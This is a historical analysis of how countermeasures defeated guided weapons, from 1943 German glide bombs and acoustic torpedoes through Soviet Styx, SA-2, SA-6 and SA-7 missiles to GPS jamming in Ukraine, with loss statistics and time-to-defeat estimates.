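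The Luftwaffe lost 112 aircraft before they could launch and another 21 on the way home, together 15 per cent of sorties. A crew flying ten missions at that loss rate had only a 20 per cent chance of returning safely from all of them. Fighters also forced the Luftwaffe to move its attacks from daylight to dusk and night, when operators were measurably less accurate. Bollinger ranks fighter cover as by far the most important factor.

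His totals allow a rough check. If every weapon carried had been launched and done as well as the rest, there would have been about 36 more hits. Fighters that stopped launches prevented at most that many, since some aircraft turned back for other reasons. If every launched weapon had responded to guidance, there would have been about 25 more hits, though some of the failures to respond may have been unrecognised jamming. If the 470 weapons that did respond had hit as often as in testing, there would have been about 184 more. Most of the shortfall therefore came from weapons that crews could steer but that still missed. Jamming, darkness, smoke screens, gunfire and the ships' own manoeuvres all contributed to those misses, but the totals don't show how much each contributed.

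Bollinger found that a bomb responding to its operator was about as likely to hit at Anzio as at Salerno, and that its chances fell markedly only after April 1944. The losses at Anzio fit his view somewhat better than C.I.C.'s. *The Luftwaffe Anti-Shipping Missile Threat During WW II* (Bogart, 1980) and Naval Gazing together list about ten ships sunk or damaged there by guided bombs. American escorts intercepted more than 100 control signals in the same weeks, which gives roughly one hit for every ten signals, close to the average for the whole campaign. C.I.C. probably saw a sharp fall after Salerno because its Salerno figure was too high.

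Jamming looks more effective later in 1944. From that spring the US Navy assigned one to three jamming ships to each important Mediterranean convoy, and C.I.C. reports that guided bombs hit no ship in those convoys, although German aircraft attacked many of them. Dozens of ships carried jammers off Normandy in June, and Bollinger thinks the jammers gave some protection by then, according to The National Interest's *Did Nazi German Smart Bombs Inspire China’s Missile Force?* The landings in southern France in August are less informative. About twenty bombs scored one hit there, but twenty bombs would score one hit or none more than half the time at the campaign's average hit rate.

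Effective jamming therefore began at the end of January 1944 if C.I.C. is right, or in about April if Bollinger is, roughly five to nine months after the bombs were first used. The Washington Times (2010), in a retired American admiral's review of Bollinger's book, says the bombs took a year to defeat completely, but that includes the destruction of the bomber units.

Germany never effectively fixed its bombs' vulnerability to jamming. Cox writes that the Germans quickly took steps against the jammers, but C.I.C. found no evidence that they ever used a frequency outside the original band. Bollinger found that they never really addressed the possibility of jamming. They may not have known that the bombs were being jammed. Naval Gazing reports that Spitfires shot down three bombers in the Ajaccio raid, including the only aircraft equipped to detect jamming of the bombs. German engineers had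 designed a wire-guided version of the Hs 293, which would have made radio jamming useless, but it never went into production.

### A torpedo that followed propeller noise

In September 1943, within weeks of the first Hs 293 attacks, German submarines began using their acoustic torpedo in large numbers. After months of study, the Allies had a better idea of what to expect this time. The US Navy had also developed its own homing torpedo, which it called the Mark 24 mine to disguise what it was.

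The German torpedo Zaunkönig ("wren") ran at 24 knots for up to 5,700 metres. An earlier model, Falke, had been available since March, but submarines fired only a few. Zaunkönig compared the sound arriving from its left and right and turned towards the louder side, so a towed noisemaker, such as the British Foxer, could draw it away.

If a noisemaker is four times as loud as the ship, the torpedo turns towards the noisemaker unless the ship is less than a quarter as far away. With the noisemaker 200 yards behind the propellers, a torpedo coming from directly ahead would turn towards the ship only within about 67 yards of the propellers. That distance falls to about 52 yards from the side and 40 from behind. The noisemaker was too small to hit easily, so the torpedo tended to pass it, turn back and circle until its battery ran out.

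Samuel Eliot Morison, the US Navy's wartime historian, wrote that every American escort on the transatlantic routes had the American version of the noisemaker by the end of September 1943. Other Allied escorts had noisemakers by the end of the year, so the homing torpedo took between a few weeks and about three months to defeat.

Early warning helped the Allies more against the torpedo than against the bombs. German engineers could have put the bombs' command link almost anywhere in the radio spectrum, so the Allies could know that a link existed without knowing which frequencies to jam. But an acoustic torpedo has to home on a sound that ships make, so the Allies could measure the noise of their own propellers and build a louder noise source before they had encountered a Zaunkönig.

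Germany developed a second Zaunkönig designed to ignore noisemakers, but testing finished too late for combat. The only submarine known to have carried it was U-534, which British aircraft sank on 5 May 1945. The Allies were able to exploit the original torpedo's weakness for at least 16 months, and stopped only because the war ended.

### How a radar seeker chooses an echo

An autopilot flew the Soviet Styx missile to the area where the target ship should be, and a small radar in the missile's nose then searched for an echo. Once the seeker had locked on to one, it ignored any echo that arrived much earlier or later. A listening period of one millionth of a second covers 150 metres of range.

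That rule removes most distractions, but the seeker cannot distinguish a ship from anything else inside the strip that reflects radio waves. Suppose a boat with an echo area of 500 square metres fires chaff that forms a cloud 200 metres to one side, with an echo area of 1,500 square metres. While both are inside the radar beam, the seeker steers roughly towards their average position, weighted by echo strength, which is 200 × 1,500/(500 + 1,500) = 150 metres from the boat. As the missile gets closer, the two echoes separate and it usually follows the stronger one.

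An electronic jammer can have a similar effect by repeating the radar's pulse after a delay. If the false echo is stronger than the real one and the delay slowly grows, the seeker's listening period shifts to follow the false echo. A delay of two millionths of a second puts the apparent target 300 metres beyond the boat. The jammer then switches off, leaving the seeker with no echo to follow.

The Israeli destroyer *Eilat* had no such protection on 21 October 1967, when Egyptian missile boats fired four Styx missiles at it from Port Said. Three hit, the fourth exploded in the water nearby, and 47 of the crew died. The *Eilat* was the first vessel sunk by missiles fired from another vessel.

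The Israeli navy built a fleet of small missile boats and equipped them with jammers and chaff. The boats needed these countermeasures because Styx had about twice the range of their own missile, Gabriel. They would have to cross some 20 kilometres under fire before they could shoot back, which takes about a quarter of an hour at 40 knots.

On 7 October 1973, the second day of the Yom Kippur War, five Israeli boats met three Syrian missile boats off Latakia. The Syrians fired first, but all their missiles missed. According to Army Technology, new electronic countermeasures jammed the missiles' guidance. The Israelis then hit all three boats with Gabriel missiles, sinking two, and destroyed the damaged third with gunfire. The following night, six Israeli boats fought four Egyptian boats off Baltim and sank three, again without losses.

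| | Styx missiles fired at Israeli warships | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| *Eilat*, October 1967 | 4 | 3 |
| All battles of October 1973 | More than 50 | 0 |

If each missile had even a 6 per cent chance of hitting, 50 shots would probably produce at least one hit, so Styx had become almost useless against these boats. But the two rows compare different targets as well as different defences. *Eilat* was a destroyer built during the Second World War, and the boats of 1973 were much smaller, faster and harder to detect. Nobody fired a comparable number of missiles at Israeli boats with their countermeasures switched off, so the record does not show how many would have missed anyway.

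Going by the dates, Israel took six years to defeat Styx, but this probably overstates how long the work took, because the countermeasures could not be proven in battle until the two sides' missile boats met. The missile remained effective against other navies in the meantime. Indian boats used it to sink Pakistani ships off Karachi in December 1971, four years after the loss of *Eilat* had made the threat widely known.

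### The SA-7 in Vietnam

The SA-7, a shoulder-fired Soviet missile, homed on the heat of an aircraft's engine. Schuster (2018), in *The SA-7 Missile*, reports that its designers relied heavily on Soviet intelligence about Redeye, a similar American missile. Egyptian troops first used it in combat in 1969. North Vietnamese troops brought it into South Vietnam when they invaded in spring 1972.

Despite three years of warning, American aircrews were poorly prepared for the SA-7. Few pilots had heard that the missile was in Vietnam, and their aircraft carried no flares to decoy it, according to HistoryNet. In early May an SA-7 brought down an O-2A observation aircraft, and more SA-7s then hit several of the helicopters that came to rescue the pilot.

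In *Archie to SAM*, a history of ground-based air defence, Werrell (2005) counts 351 missiles fired at American aircraft in 221 incidents between 29 April and 1 September. The missiles shot down 17 aeroplanes and nine helicopters.

| Type of aircraft | Missiles fired for each one shot down | Chance that one missile succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Helicopters | 1.8 | 56% |
| Slow aeroplanes | 10 | 10% |
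| F-4 jet fighters | 135 | 0.7% |

The ratios imply that only one F-4 was lost, because two losses would have required 270 missiles and brought the total above 351. A rate based on one loss is uncertain, and the true chance could have been as high as 4 per cent, which is still well below the figure for slow aeroplanes.

The target's speed made such a large difference because the early SA-7 had to chase its target from behind. If the missile averages 430 metres a second and can travel 3,000 metres, it flies for about seven seconds. A helicopter moving away at 50 metres a second covers 350 metres in that time, so the soldier can fire from up to 2,650 metres behind it. A jet at 250 metres a second covers 1,750 metres, so it is safe beyond 1,250 metres. It also crosses that shorter distance in five seconds, which leaves the soldier very little time to aim.

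American crews dropped flares, but Werrell considers flying faster and higher the most effective response. The missile could not reach much above 10,000 feet. Pilots could make both changes as soon as they knew the missile's limits, without anyone having to understand the seeker in detail.

The losses suggest that this worked within a few months. HistoryNet attributes 16 losses around Quang Tri in May and June to the SA-7. If Werrell's total of 26 includes all of them, at most ten came in July and August, and the rate fell from about eight a month to five or fewer. The two counts may not match exactly, and we cannot tell how much of the fall came from better tactics without knowing how many missiles the North Vietnamese fired each month.

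The missile still did much of what its owners wanted. Aircraft that stayed high were less useful to the troops they were supporting, and Werrell notes that the threat forced some types, such as the propeller-driven A-1 attack aircraft, out of use. Soviet designers soon added a filter to help the seeker reject flares, and the SA-7 had it by the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973. The filter improved only the seeker, so the missile's limits on speed and altitude remained.

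| Weapon | First combat use | Effective countermeasure | Time to defeat | Owner's repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fritz X and Hs 293 | July and August 1943 | January to April 1944 | 5–9 months | None in service |
| Zaunkönig torpedo | September 1943 | Late September to December 1943 | Up to 3 months | Ready in 1945, too late for combat |
| Styx | October 1967 | October 1973, by Israel | 6 years | None by the end of the 1973 war |
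| SA-7 | 1969 in Egypt; April 1972 in Vietnam | Summer 1972 | About 3 years, or 2–4 months in Vietnam | Filter against flares by October 1973 |

### Seekers that reject flares

A flare is much smaller than an aircraft's engine but burns hotter, so it can give off as much heat or more. As Proietti explains in the online reference work Emsopedia, the higher temperature also makes the flare distinguishable from an engine, because hotter objects radiate a larger share of their energy at short wavelengths.

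A seeker could distinguish a flare from a jet pipe by comparing the energy received at two wavelengths. An ideal radiator at 900 kelvin, about the temperature of a hot jet pipe, gives off 0.6 times as much energy at a wavelength of 2 micrometres as at 4. At 2,200 kelvin, a plausible temperature for a flare, it gives off about five times as much. A seeker with a detector for each wavelength could ignore any source whose 2-to-4-micrometre ratio was above 2, however bright it was.

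An opponent who knew that rule could make a flare burning at 1,300 kelvin, which has a ratio of about 1.9. The flare would need roughly eight times as much burning surface to give off the same total energy, so the aircraft could carry fewer of them. Seekers can also reject a flare by its shape or position, or because it suddenly brightens or falls behind the aircraft. Each of these tests needs a threshold, which designers have to set using the flares they have.

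The US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division (FTD, 1974) reported airborne trials at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida of standard American flares against both the American Falcon missile and the Soviet Atoll. Such trials showed American crews how well their flares worked against a real Soviet seeker, but could not show how an American seeker would respond to Soviet flares.

The Air Force found that out in 1987. *Personal account of USAF Cold War MiG squadron* (Palmer, 2012) reproduces part of journalist Bill Sweetman's interview with a former member of a secret American unit that flew Soviet-made fighters in Nevada. The CIA gave the unit a flare dispenser from a Soviet Su-25 attack aircraft shot down in Afghanistan, and mechanics had it working on a MiG-21 four hours later.

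The unit tested Soviet flares against the AIM-9P, a version of the American Sidewinder missile designed to reject flares. The missile ignored American flares and went for the aircraft, but it followed the Soviet ones. "We had designed it to reject American flares," the airman explained. The Soviet flares were dirty, no two looked the same, and they differed from American flares in burn time, brightness and how they separated from the aircraft.

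The airman gave this first-hand account many years later and did not say how many trials there were, so a failure rate can't be calculated from it. His explanation is plausible, since flare-rejecting seekers test features such as burn time, brightness and separation. The uneven Soviet manufacturing may also have helped, because a threshold that catches one flare may miss another that burns differently.

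The airman added that the unit had the same trouble with copies of Soviet air-defence missile systems, which never matched the real equipment when it finally arrived. Engineers often have to rely on such copies. In the U.S. Army's *Protecting Army aircraft from missiles involves constant battle to counter adversaries*, a specialist says that when an enemy missile is unavailable, developers of a countermeasure usually find or build a substitute that is close enough. The AIM-9P's designers also had a substitute, but nobody knew it was not close enough until the dispenser arrived from Afghanistan.

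## Air-defence missiles: the SA-2 over Vietnam and the SA-6 against Israel

American pilots faced the SA-2, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile, over North Vietnam from July 1965. The missile had no seeker. Crews on the ground steered it by radio, so every shot involved several transmissions that an opponent could intercept. The United States was testing a jammer against it by the end of 1963 but did not use such jammers regularly until January 1967. Israel knew much less about the SA-6, a later Soviet missile, when Israeli forces first faced it in October 1973.

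### How an SA-2 crew engaged an aircraft

A search radar, usually the type the West called Spoon Rest, could detect an aircraft about 115 miles away. Its crew passed the target to Fan Song, a tracking radar with about a third of that range. Fan Song swept one flat beam from side to side and another up and down to measure the aircraft's bearing, height and distance. According to Nalty's *Electronic Countermeasures in the Air War Against North Vietnam*, an official US Air Force history, a beacon on the missile let the same aerials track it too. A computer compared the two paths, and a separate transmitter sent steering commands to the missile.

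| Time | What happened | What could warn a pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 30–40 seconds before launch | Operators doubled Fan Song's pulse rate to sharpen the picture | The faster pulses |
| Launch | The booster rocket ignited | A cloud of dust and a smoke trail |
| Within 4 seconds after launch | The guidance transmitter came on | The guidance signal |
| About 23 seconds after launch | A command from the ground armed the warhead | – |
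| 57–63 seconds after launch | The missile destroyed itself if it had missed | – |

The SA-2 could reach an aircraft about 20 miles from its launcher, and its warhead was lethal within 150 to 200 feet. But the missile was 35 feet long and easy to see in clear weather. A pilot who saw one coming dived towards it, waited for it to change direction and then pulled up as hard as possible.

This worked because the missile flew about four times as fast as a fighter-bomber. Following a curve requires a sideways acceleration equal to speed squared divided by the curve's radius, so the missile needed about 16 times the acceleration to follow the same curve. A pilot who turned too early gave the missile time to correct its course. Porter's wartime Air Force report, *Air Tactics Against NVN Air/Ground Defenses* (1967), describes an F-105 pilot who dived to 200 feet, waited until the missile was too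 close to turn, and pulled up. The missile exploded about 500 feet below the aircraft.

### Eight years' notice

The Soviet Union showed the SA-2 in a Moscow parade in 1957. In 1959 a Chinese crew used one to shoot down a Taiwanese reconnaissance aircraft, and in May 1960 Soviet crews shot down the American U-2 flown by Gary Powers. *The SA-2 and Wild Weasel* (Barker, 1994) reports that the Soviet crews fired about 14 missiles that day, of which twelve hit nothing and one hit a Soviet fighter.

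American reconnaissance aircraft photographed the first missile site under construction in North Vietnam in April 1965. Washington refused to let the Air Force bomb it, partly for fear of killing Soviet advisers. One senior Pentagon official, John McNaughton, thought the missiles were a bluff.

On 23 July an American electronic reconnaissance aircraft picked up a Fan Song signal. The next morning another signal came moments before two missiles rose towards four F-4 fighters west of Hanoi. The first missile destroyed one fighter and damaged the other three, which were flying close together.

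The Air Force retaliated on 27 July with 46 F-105s by Nalty's count, or 54 by Porter's. Some crossed their targets at 50 to 100 feet, too low for the missiles but within range of every gun. Gunners shot down four aircraft and damaged a fifth, which collided with its escort on the way home. Photographs then showed that one of the two missile sites was probably a dummy and the other was empty.

American fighter crews had trained to avoid missiles by flying low. Porter considered this sensible for a long flight across the Soviet Union, where defenders could not put guns everywhere, but not for a short flight over a small country full of them. Machine guns and light anti-aircraft guns caused 90 per cent of American losses over North Vietnam between March and December 1965. The missile indirectly caused some of those losses by forcing aircraft down into the guns' range.

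### Drones that attracted missiles

American forces used drones first to find missile sites and then to record the SA-2's signals. On 31 August 1965 a transport aircraft launched two drones towards Hanoi. North Vietnamese radars switched on, and aircraft listening for their signals located three of the radars to within about 2 miles. Four F-105s searched the most promising area but found no missiles, and gunfire brought down one F-105.

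The flight of 13 February 1966 was more productive. The drone's operators could fit it with devices that enlarged its radar echo to resemble a U-2's, much like the drones in the Cuba plan that the Americans had cancelled in 1962. A crew south of Hanoi destroyed the drone with an SA-2, but the drone first relayed the missile's tracking, guidance and fuze signals to an aircraft over the South China Sea.

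Work on radar warning equipment and countermeasures for the SA-2 began before these signals were recorded, although HistoryNet credits the signals with leading to both and calls them the missing links in American knowledge of the missile. In October and November 1965, Air Force crews in Florida had tested receivers that detected the guidance signal, and a pod meant to jam Fan Song was already more than two years old. The fuze signal was probably the most valuable new information, because the fuze worked only near its target, where a crewed aircraft was unlikely to survive long enough to record it.

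### Why the jamming pods took so long

In 1957 Tactical Air Command, which ran the Air Force's fighter-bombers, was considering a jammer in a detachable pod. By the end of 1963 the Air Force was testing five types of pod, all called QRC-160, including one designed to jam the SA-2's Fan Song radar. The command had little money for jammers and no room for them inside its small aircraft. Strategic bombers, which were meant to fly into the Soviet Union, had much better jammers.

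The first pods sent to Southeast Asia, in the spring of 1965, failed for mechanical reasons. They could not withstand the stresses of high-speed flight, and their shape twisted the aircraft's wing tips. The Air Force withdrew them shortly before the missile's first kill.

Tests of a sturdier version began in Florida in January 1966. Nalty writes that it involved no radical change, so the months after the failed deployment went mainly into making the same kind of jammer sturdy enough to fly. Early results were good, but the first 25 pods did not reach Thailand for a combat trial until September. Regular use began about three years after the 1963 tests. About 16 months passed before the failed deployment, another nine before the sturdier pod was ready for testing, eight more before its combat trial, and three or four more before regular use. Little of this time can have been spent working out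 how Fan Song worked.

### Hiding four aircraft with noise

The pod covered Fan Song's frequencies with noise. The noise travelled only one way, to the radar, which gave it an advantage over the echo of a pulse that had to travel out and back. The U-boats' radar receivers had the same advantage, but the pod's shrank as the aircraft approached the radar. Two pods hid a single aircraft until it was about 9 to 12 miles from the missile site. Closer than that, the operator could see the aircraft's echo through the noise.

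This distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the jamming power. Four aircraft with two pods each produce four times the power of one, so if all four are inside the radar's beam, the distance halves to about 5 or 6 miles. The SA-2 could not hit anything within about 6 miles of its launcher, because it needed that distance to shed its booster, arm its fuze and start its guidance. In principle, therefore, a formation of four could stay hidden until it was too close to shoot at.

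Pilots had to fly steadily to benefit from the jamming pods, because the pods sent most of their power downwards in level flight. Steep turns had protected pilots in 1965, but they now pointed the strongest jamming away from the radar and exposed the aircraft.

The trial ran from 26 September to 8 October 1966, and F-105s based at Takhli in Thailand flew 19 missions. On the last day, three flights of four attacked an oil depot near Hanoi. In the first flight, one aircraft's jamming pods failed and another aircraft had none. Heavy shells damaged the aircraft with failed pods, and a missile narrowly missed it. The other two had working pods and met only light or moderate fire. The third flight flew straight and level towards the target between 12,000 and 16,000 feet, an altitude that Porter considered suicidal without jamming. Its pilots saw neither missiles nor heavy shells, although six Fan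 Song radars were transmitting in the area.

These results were encouraging, but North Vietnamese crews fired only one missile during the trial, at an aircraft that was not jamming. The trial could not show how often missiles would miss a jamming aircraft.

### What the kill rates show

Werrell gives the number of missiles North Vietnamese crews fired per aircraft shot down in 1965–68. The last two rows of the table come from his totals for the American bombing campaigns of 1972, Linebacker and Linebacker II.

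| Period | Missiles per aircraft lost | Chance that one missile succeeded | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | About 18 | 5.6% | Evasive turns and first attacks on sites |
| 1966 | 35 | 2.9% | Better warning receivers; missiles that homed on radars |
| 1967 | 57 | 1.8% | Regular use of pods |
| 1968 | 107 | 0.9% | Jamming of the missile's beacon; fewer heavily defended targets |
| Linebacker, 1972 | 60 | 1.7% | Renewed bombing of the north |
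| Linebacker II, December 1972 | 71 | 1.4% | Large raids by B-52 bombers |

The SA-2's chance of success fell by half between 1965 and 1966, when hardly any fighter-bombers had jamming pods. Evasive turns probably explain much of the drop. Porter reviewed five aircraft that missiles had probably shot down in July and August 1966. Two had taken no evasive action, a third had only just begun to, and a fourth may have been shot down by gunfire instead.

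The further fall in 1967 fits the arrival of pods. It is harder to attribute to EB-66 aircraft, which jammed radars from a distance, because missiles and fighters were pushing these aircraft away from Hanoi, and by July 1967 they were too far away to affect the Fan Song radars there.

The change of targets seriously complicates the evidence for 1968, because President Johnson stopped the bombing of the most heavily defended areas on 1 April. But the Americans had already begun jamming the beacon that let Fan Song follow its own missile. Between December 1967 and the April restrictions, North Vietnamese crews fired nearly 500 missiles at F-105s that were hunting missile sites and shot down three, a success rate of about 0.6 per cent. Two of the three aircraft had been jamming Fan Song's tracking beam instead of the beacon.

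The effect of attacks on missile sites is harder to isolate. Two-seat fighters called Wild Weasels carried receivers that led them towards transmitting radars. From April 1966 they also fired the Shrike, a missile that homed on radar signals. The Air Force launched 107 Shrikes by mid-July, with one confirmed hit and 38 probable ones. The Shrikes still led operators of gun-aiming radars in southern North Vietnam to cut their transmissions from ten or twelve minutes to two or three. But the Wild Weasels lost five aircraft in less than two months that summer, and only four were fit to fly in early September.

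North Vietnam also increased its missile firings from an average of about 30 a month in the first 11 months to 270 a month between July 1966 and October 1967. At Werrell's ratios, aircraft losses to missiles rose from one or two a month to nearly five, even though each missile was much less likely to hit. Crews with more missiles may also have taken poorer shots, which would have lowered the success rate even without American countermeasures.

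Tallies of missiles fired per aircraft lost differ. Porter counted one aircraft lost for every 11 missiles up to 25 April 1966 and one for every 13 in late July, which would mean that the missile had lost little of its effectiveness by that summer. The later figures are better supported. A Stanford electronics specialist quoted by Nalty gave one loss per 35 missiles before the pod trial and one per 60 after it, close to Werrell's ratios for 1966 and 1967.

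Overall loss rates do not settle the matter, because the estimates disagree and include losses to guns and fighters. *Rolling Thunder to Linebacker* (White, 2014) cites an earlier historian's figures, in which the loss rate rose from one aircraft per 650 sorties in the 1965–68 campaign to one per 555 in Linebacker. In White's own calculation, the rate fell from one per 591 in 1967 to one per 777 in Linebacker.

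### Air Force pods and Navy jammers

The US Air Force and Navy provide a better comparison, because both attacked the area around Hanoi and Haiphong in 1967 but only the Air Force used noise pods. Werrell reports that in the first nine months of that year the Air Force lost five aircraft there and the Navy lost about 20. These figures must count only losses to missiles, because Werrell attributes about 16 per cent of the Air Force's losses in the area to missiles, which would be less than one aircraft if five were the total.

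| January–September 1967 | Air Force | Navy |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft lost to missiles | 5 | About 20 |
| Missiles' share of all losses | About 16% | About half |
| Implied losses to guns and fighters | About 26 | About 20 |

The Air Force lost at least as many aircraft to other causes as the Navy did, so it was not simply avoiding danger. In 1966 missiles had caused half of its losses in the area. If that share had not changed, missiles would have shot down about 26 of its aircraft in these nine months, but they shot down five, about 80 per cent fewer. Nalty mentions a separate before-and-after comparison in which the Air Force's loss rate was 75 per cent lower with pods than without them, but considers it far from conclusive.

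An 80 per cent reduction is only a rough estimate. The pods let pilots fly above the light guns, which should have reduced losses to gunfire and so made the missiles' share of losses look larger. But the close formations that jamming required were more vulnerable to fighters. The two services also approached from different directions and attacked different targets.

From September 1965, some Navy aircraft carried the ALQ-51, a built-in deception jammer that gave the Fan Song radar a false position for the aircraft. Comparing the Navy with the Air Force therefore means comparing two kinds of jamming. The Air Force also tried the ALQ-51, on reconnaissance aircraft that usually flew alone. North Vietnamese crews fired so heavily at the false positions that damage to the real aircraft seemed inevitable, and the Air Force replaced the jammer with noise pods.

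The best date for an effective countermeasure to the SA-2 over North Vietnam is January 1967, about 18 months after the missile's first kill there. Evasive turns helped earlier, but estimates of how much are too inconsistent to support an earlier date. Jamming pods reduced losses to missiles and also let pilots bomb from 12,000 to 15,000 feet, above the reach of most guns.

### How North Vietnam adapted

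North Vietnamese crews were already changing their methods before the pods arrived. On 25 February 1966 an American electronic warfare aircraft flew past the city of Vinh while other radars tracked it. The Fan Song radar probably stayed in "dummy load", warmed up but sending no power to its aerials. The Americans heard one weak burst from it seven minutes before the missile exploded, and a strong signal only in the last two minutes. An operator then needed 10 to 15 seconds to identify the guidance signal and start jamming it. The missile burst about five seconds later, and one of the six crew members died.

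This method made a missile launch harder to detect, and relying on other radars protected the Fan Song radar from Shrike missiles. It needed no new hardware but did require good communications between radar sites.

Crews learned to fire at the source of the jamming from the pods. A jammer appears on a radar screen as a bright line, which shows its direction but not its distance. Crews at two radars some distance apart could each report a direction by telephone or radio, and the aircraft was where the lines crossed. This was less accurate than normal tracking, but the Fan Song radar had to transmit only briefly.

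In November 1967 missiles shot down eight aircraft in four days, even though the aircraft carried jamming pods. Investigators found that some Fan Song radars had moved to a slightly lower frequency, outside the band the pods covered. The pilots had also bunched together to tighten their bombing pattern, which made the source of the jamming easy to aim at. The Air Force immediately ordered crews to retune the pods and spread out.

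Crews also began aiming some missiles by eye, through a sight mounted on Fan Song's aerial. Werrell dates this to the autumn of 1967 and Nalty to 1968. The sight was immune to jamming but needed good visibility, and the crew still had to transmit steering commands. It also made ambushes possible, in which one Fan Song transmitted to hold the pilots' attention while another site tracked them silently and fired from a different direction.

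None of these changes fully restored the missile's performance. Its low success rate in early 1968 shows that the Americans were keeping ahead, but it was almost twice as high in the 1972 Linebacker campaign. The exploitation window therefore lasted at least ten months, until November 1967, and arguably until the end of the war.

During Linebacker II, in December 1972, North Vietnamese missile crews noticed that the B-52s all turned sharply after dropping their bombs, which tilted their jammers away from the radars below. The crews fired salvos at the turning point. They also used a radar on a frequency the Americans had not expected. On 20 December high winds left only four of 27 groups of bombers with chaff cover when they dropped their bombs. The Air Force then varied the bombers' routes and heights and spread chaff over a much wider area. It lost no aircraft on the last two nights, but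 by then North Vietnam had run out of missiles.

### The gap in Israel's jamming

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973 under the protection of about 200 missile batteries, some 80 of them equipped with the SA-6. Western observers had seen this missile in 1967, but nobody had faced it in combat. Three missiles fitted on a tracked vehicle, so a battery could move with an army. The SA-6 could hit low-flying aircraft, and its engine left little smoke for a pilot to notice. It homed on radar energy reflected from its target. (Werrell describes it as heat-seeking in its final approach, which appears to be a mistake.)

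Israel had used American jamming pods since 1970, but its jammers did not cover the frequencies of the SA-6's radars. The United States had restricted sales of jamming equipment, and Israel's air force had neglected it after easy victories. At one point the air force had removed jammers from its aircraft to make them faster and more agile.

Israel may have lost 30 to 40 aircraft on the first day and 78 to 90 in the first week. A US Army study that Werrell cites attributes 109 losses over the whole war to the following causes.

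| Cause | Israeli aircraft lost |
|---|---|
| SA-2, SA-3 and SA-6 missiles | 40 |
| Anti-aircraft guns | 31 |
| Missiles and guns together | 6 |
| Shoulder-fired SA-7 missiles | 4 |
| Other causes | 28 |

The study does not separate the SA-6 from the two older missiles, so the SA-6's own success rate remains unknown. As in Vietnam, the missiles also drove aircraft down towards guns, here the radar-aimed, four-barrelled ZSU-23-4. Israel lost aircraft on just over 1 per cent of sorties, compared with 4 per cent in the 1967 war. But it lost about twice as many aircraft in total as in 1967, and it briefly stopped flying within 10 to 15 miles of the Suez Canal, where its soldiers needed support.

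### Improvising under fire

Israeli crews packed chaff into their aircraft's speed brakes and released it by opening them, a trick that American F-4 squadrons had used in 1967. Observers in helicopters watched for launches and radioed warnings to pilots. Israel also received improved American pods and put jammers on the ground, in helicopters and in transport aircraft. No count of missiles fired and aircraft hit before and after these changes is available, so their effectiveness against the SA-6 is unknown.

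Attacks on the batteries had clearer results. The SA-6 climbed at a shallow angle after launch, so pilots dived on its launchers from almost directly above. The air force destroyed half of Syria's missile batteries in four days, and the Syrians used up their supply of SA-6s. On the Egyptian front, the army did most of the damage to the batteries. Israeli troops crossed the canal on 16 October and overran four missile sites by midday. By the end of the war, ground and air forces had destroyed about 40 of the 55 to 60 batteries that Egypt had in action.

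Israel had regained control of the air by late October, but without showing that it had an answer to the SA-6's guidance.

### The Bekaa Valley, June 1982

In April 1981 Syria moved 19 missile batteries, including SA-6s, into Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. Israel had about 14 months to study them there before attacking them on 9 June 1982.

The attack began with drones. Syrian crews mistook them for aircraft and switched on their radars. Israeli reconnaissance aircraft measured the radars' positions and frequencies and passed them to the attacking force within moments, so Israeli crews could tune their jammers to the frequencies in use instead of guessing the band in advance, as they had in 1973. Aircraft and ground launchers then fired missiles that homed on the radars, and other aircraft followed with bombs. Artillery also shelled the batteries, and commandos had destroyed a control centre just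 before the air attack.

By the end of the day Israel had destroyed 17 batteries and badly damaged two. It lost between three and six aircraft in that summer's brief campaign against Syria. The Syrians had made the attack easier by failing to dig in and by placing their radars badly. They also lit smoke screens, which showed Israeli pilots where to look.

The decoys and jamming exploited how the radars and their crews responded to approaching aircraft, and would count as a defeat of the system's logic even if no bombs had been dropped. They probably worked, because the attackers had to survive long enough to reach their targets and Israeli losses were low.

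| Missile | First combat use in these wars | Known beforehand | Effective countermeasure | Time to defeat | Owner's repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-2 | 24 July 1965 | Since 1957 | Jamming pods, January 1967 | About 18 months | Partial, from November 1967 |
| SA-6 | October 1973 | Since 1967, but not its performance in combat | June 1982 at the latest | At most 8 years and 8 months | None in 1982 |

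As with the Styx anti-ship missile, the figure for the SA-6 is an upper limit, because Israel fought no comparable battle between 1973 and 1982 in which it could have shown that a countermeasure worked.

Syria sent more missile units into the Bekaa Valley to replace those it had lost, but did not correct the weaknesses that had caused the losses. Israel destroyed another 11 batteries on the second day.

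## Satellite-guided weapons, radio-controlled drones and missile defence in Ukraine

In 1982 Israel measured the frequencies of Syria's radars before jamming them. Russia did not need to do this when Ukraine began firing American satellite-guided weapons in 2022, because the Global Positioning System (GPS) uses the same published frequencies everywhere. Russian forces still needed about a year to ruin the accuracy of the Excalibur artillery shell, the best-documented of these weapons. A widely repeated claim is that this took six weeks, and similarly short figures circulate for drones.

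### Jamming and false signals

The Excalibur artillery shell carries a GPS receiver, which calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. Gunners load the target's coordinates before firing, and the shell steers towards them in flight.

The satellite signals are very weak after travelling about 20,200 kilometres. *Jamming JDAM*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI, compares them with the output of the R-330Zh, a Russian army jammer that transmits about 10 kilowatts. At the edge of the jammer's 30-kilometre range, its signal is still more than 10 million times stronger than the satellite signal.

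American weapons can use encrypted military signals and reject anything without the right code, but strong enough noise stops the receiver from picking up the code. *Electronic warfare* (2023), an article in The Economist, quotes an estimate that the newest military signal, M-code, is about eight times harder to jam. If that means jamming it takes eight times the power, a jammer's range against M-code would be shorter by a factor of about 2.8 (the square root of eight). A jammer that blocked an ordinary receiver at 30 kilometres would then block an M-code receiver at about 11. Some receivers may also be able to ignore signals from the jammer's direction, but this works less well against several jammers in different places.

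Spoofing is deception jamming aimed at a navigation receiver. Watling and Sylvia (2025) explain in *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations* that a transmitter on the satellites' frequency can overpower their signals and supply a false location and time. Encryption makes such a signal much harder to forge, but an opponent might record the real signal and rebroadcast it more strongly. A delay of one millionth of a second would add 300 metres to the apparent distance from a satellite.

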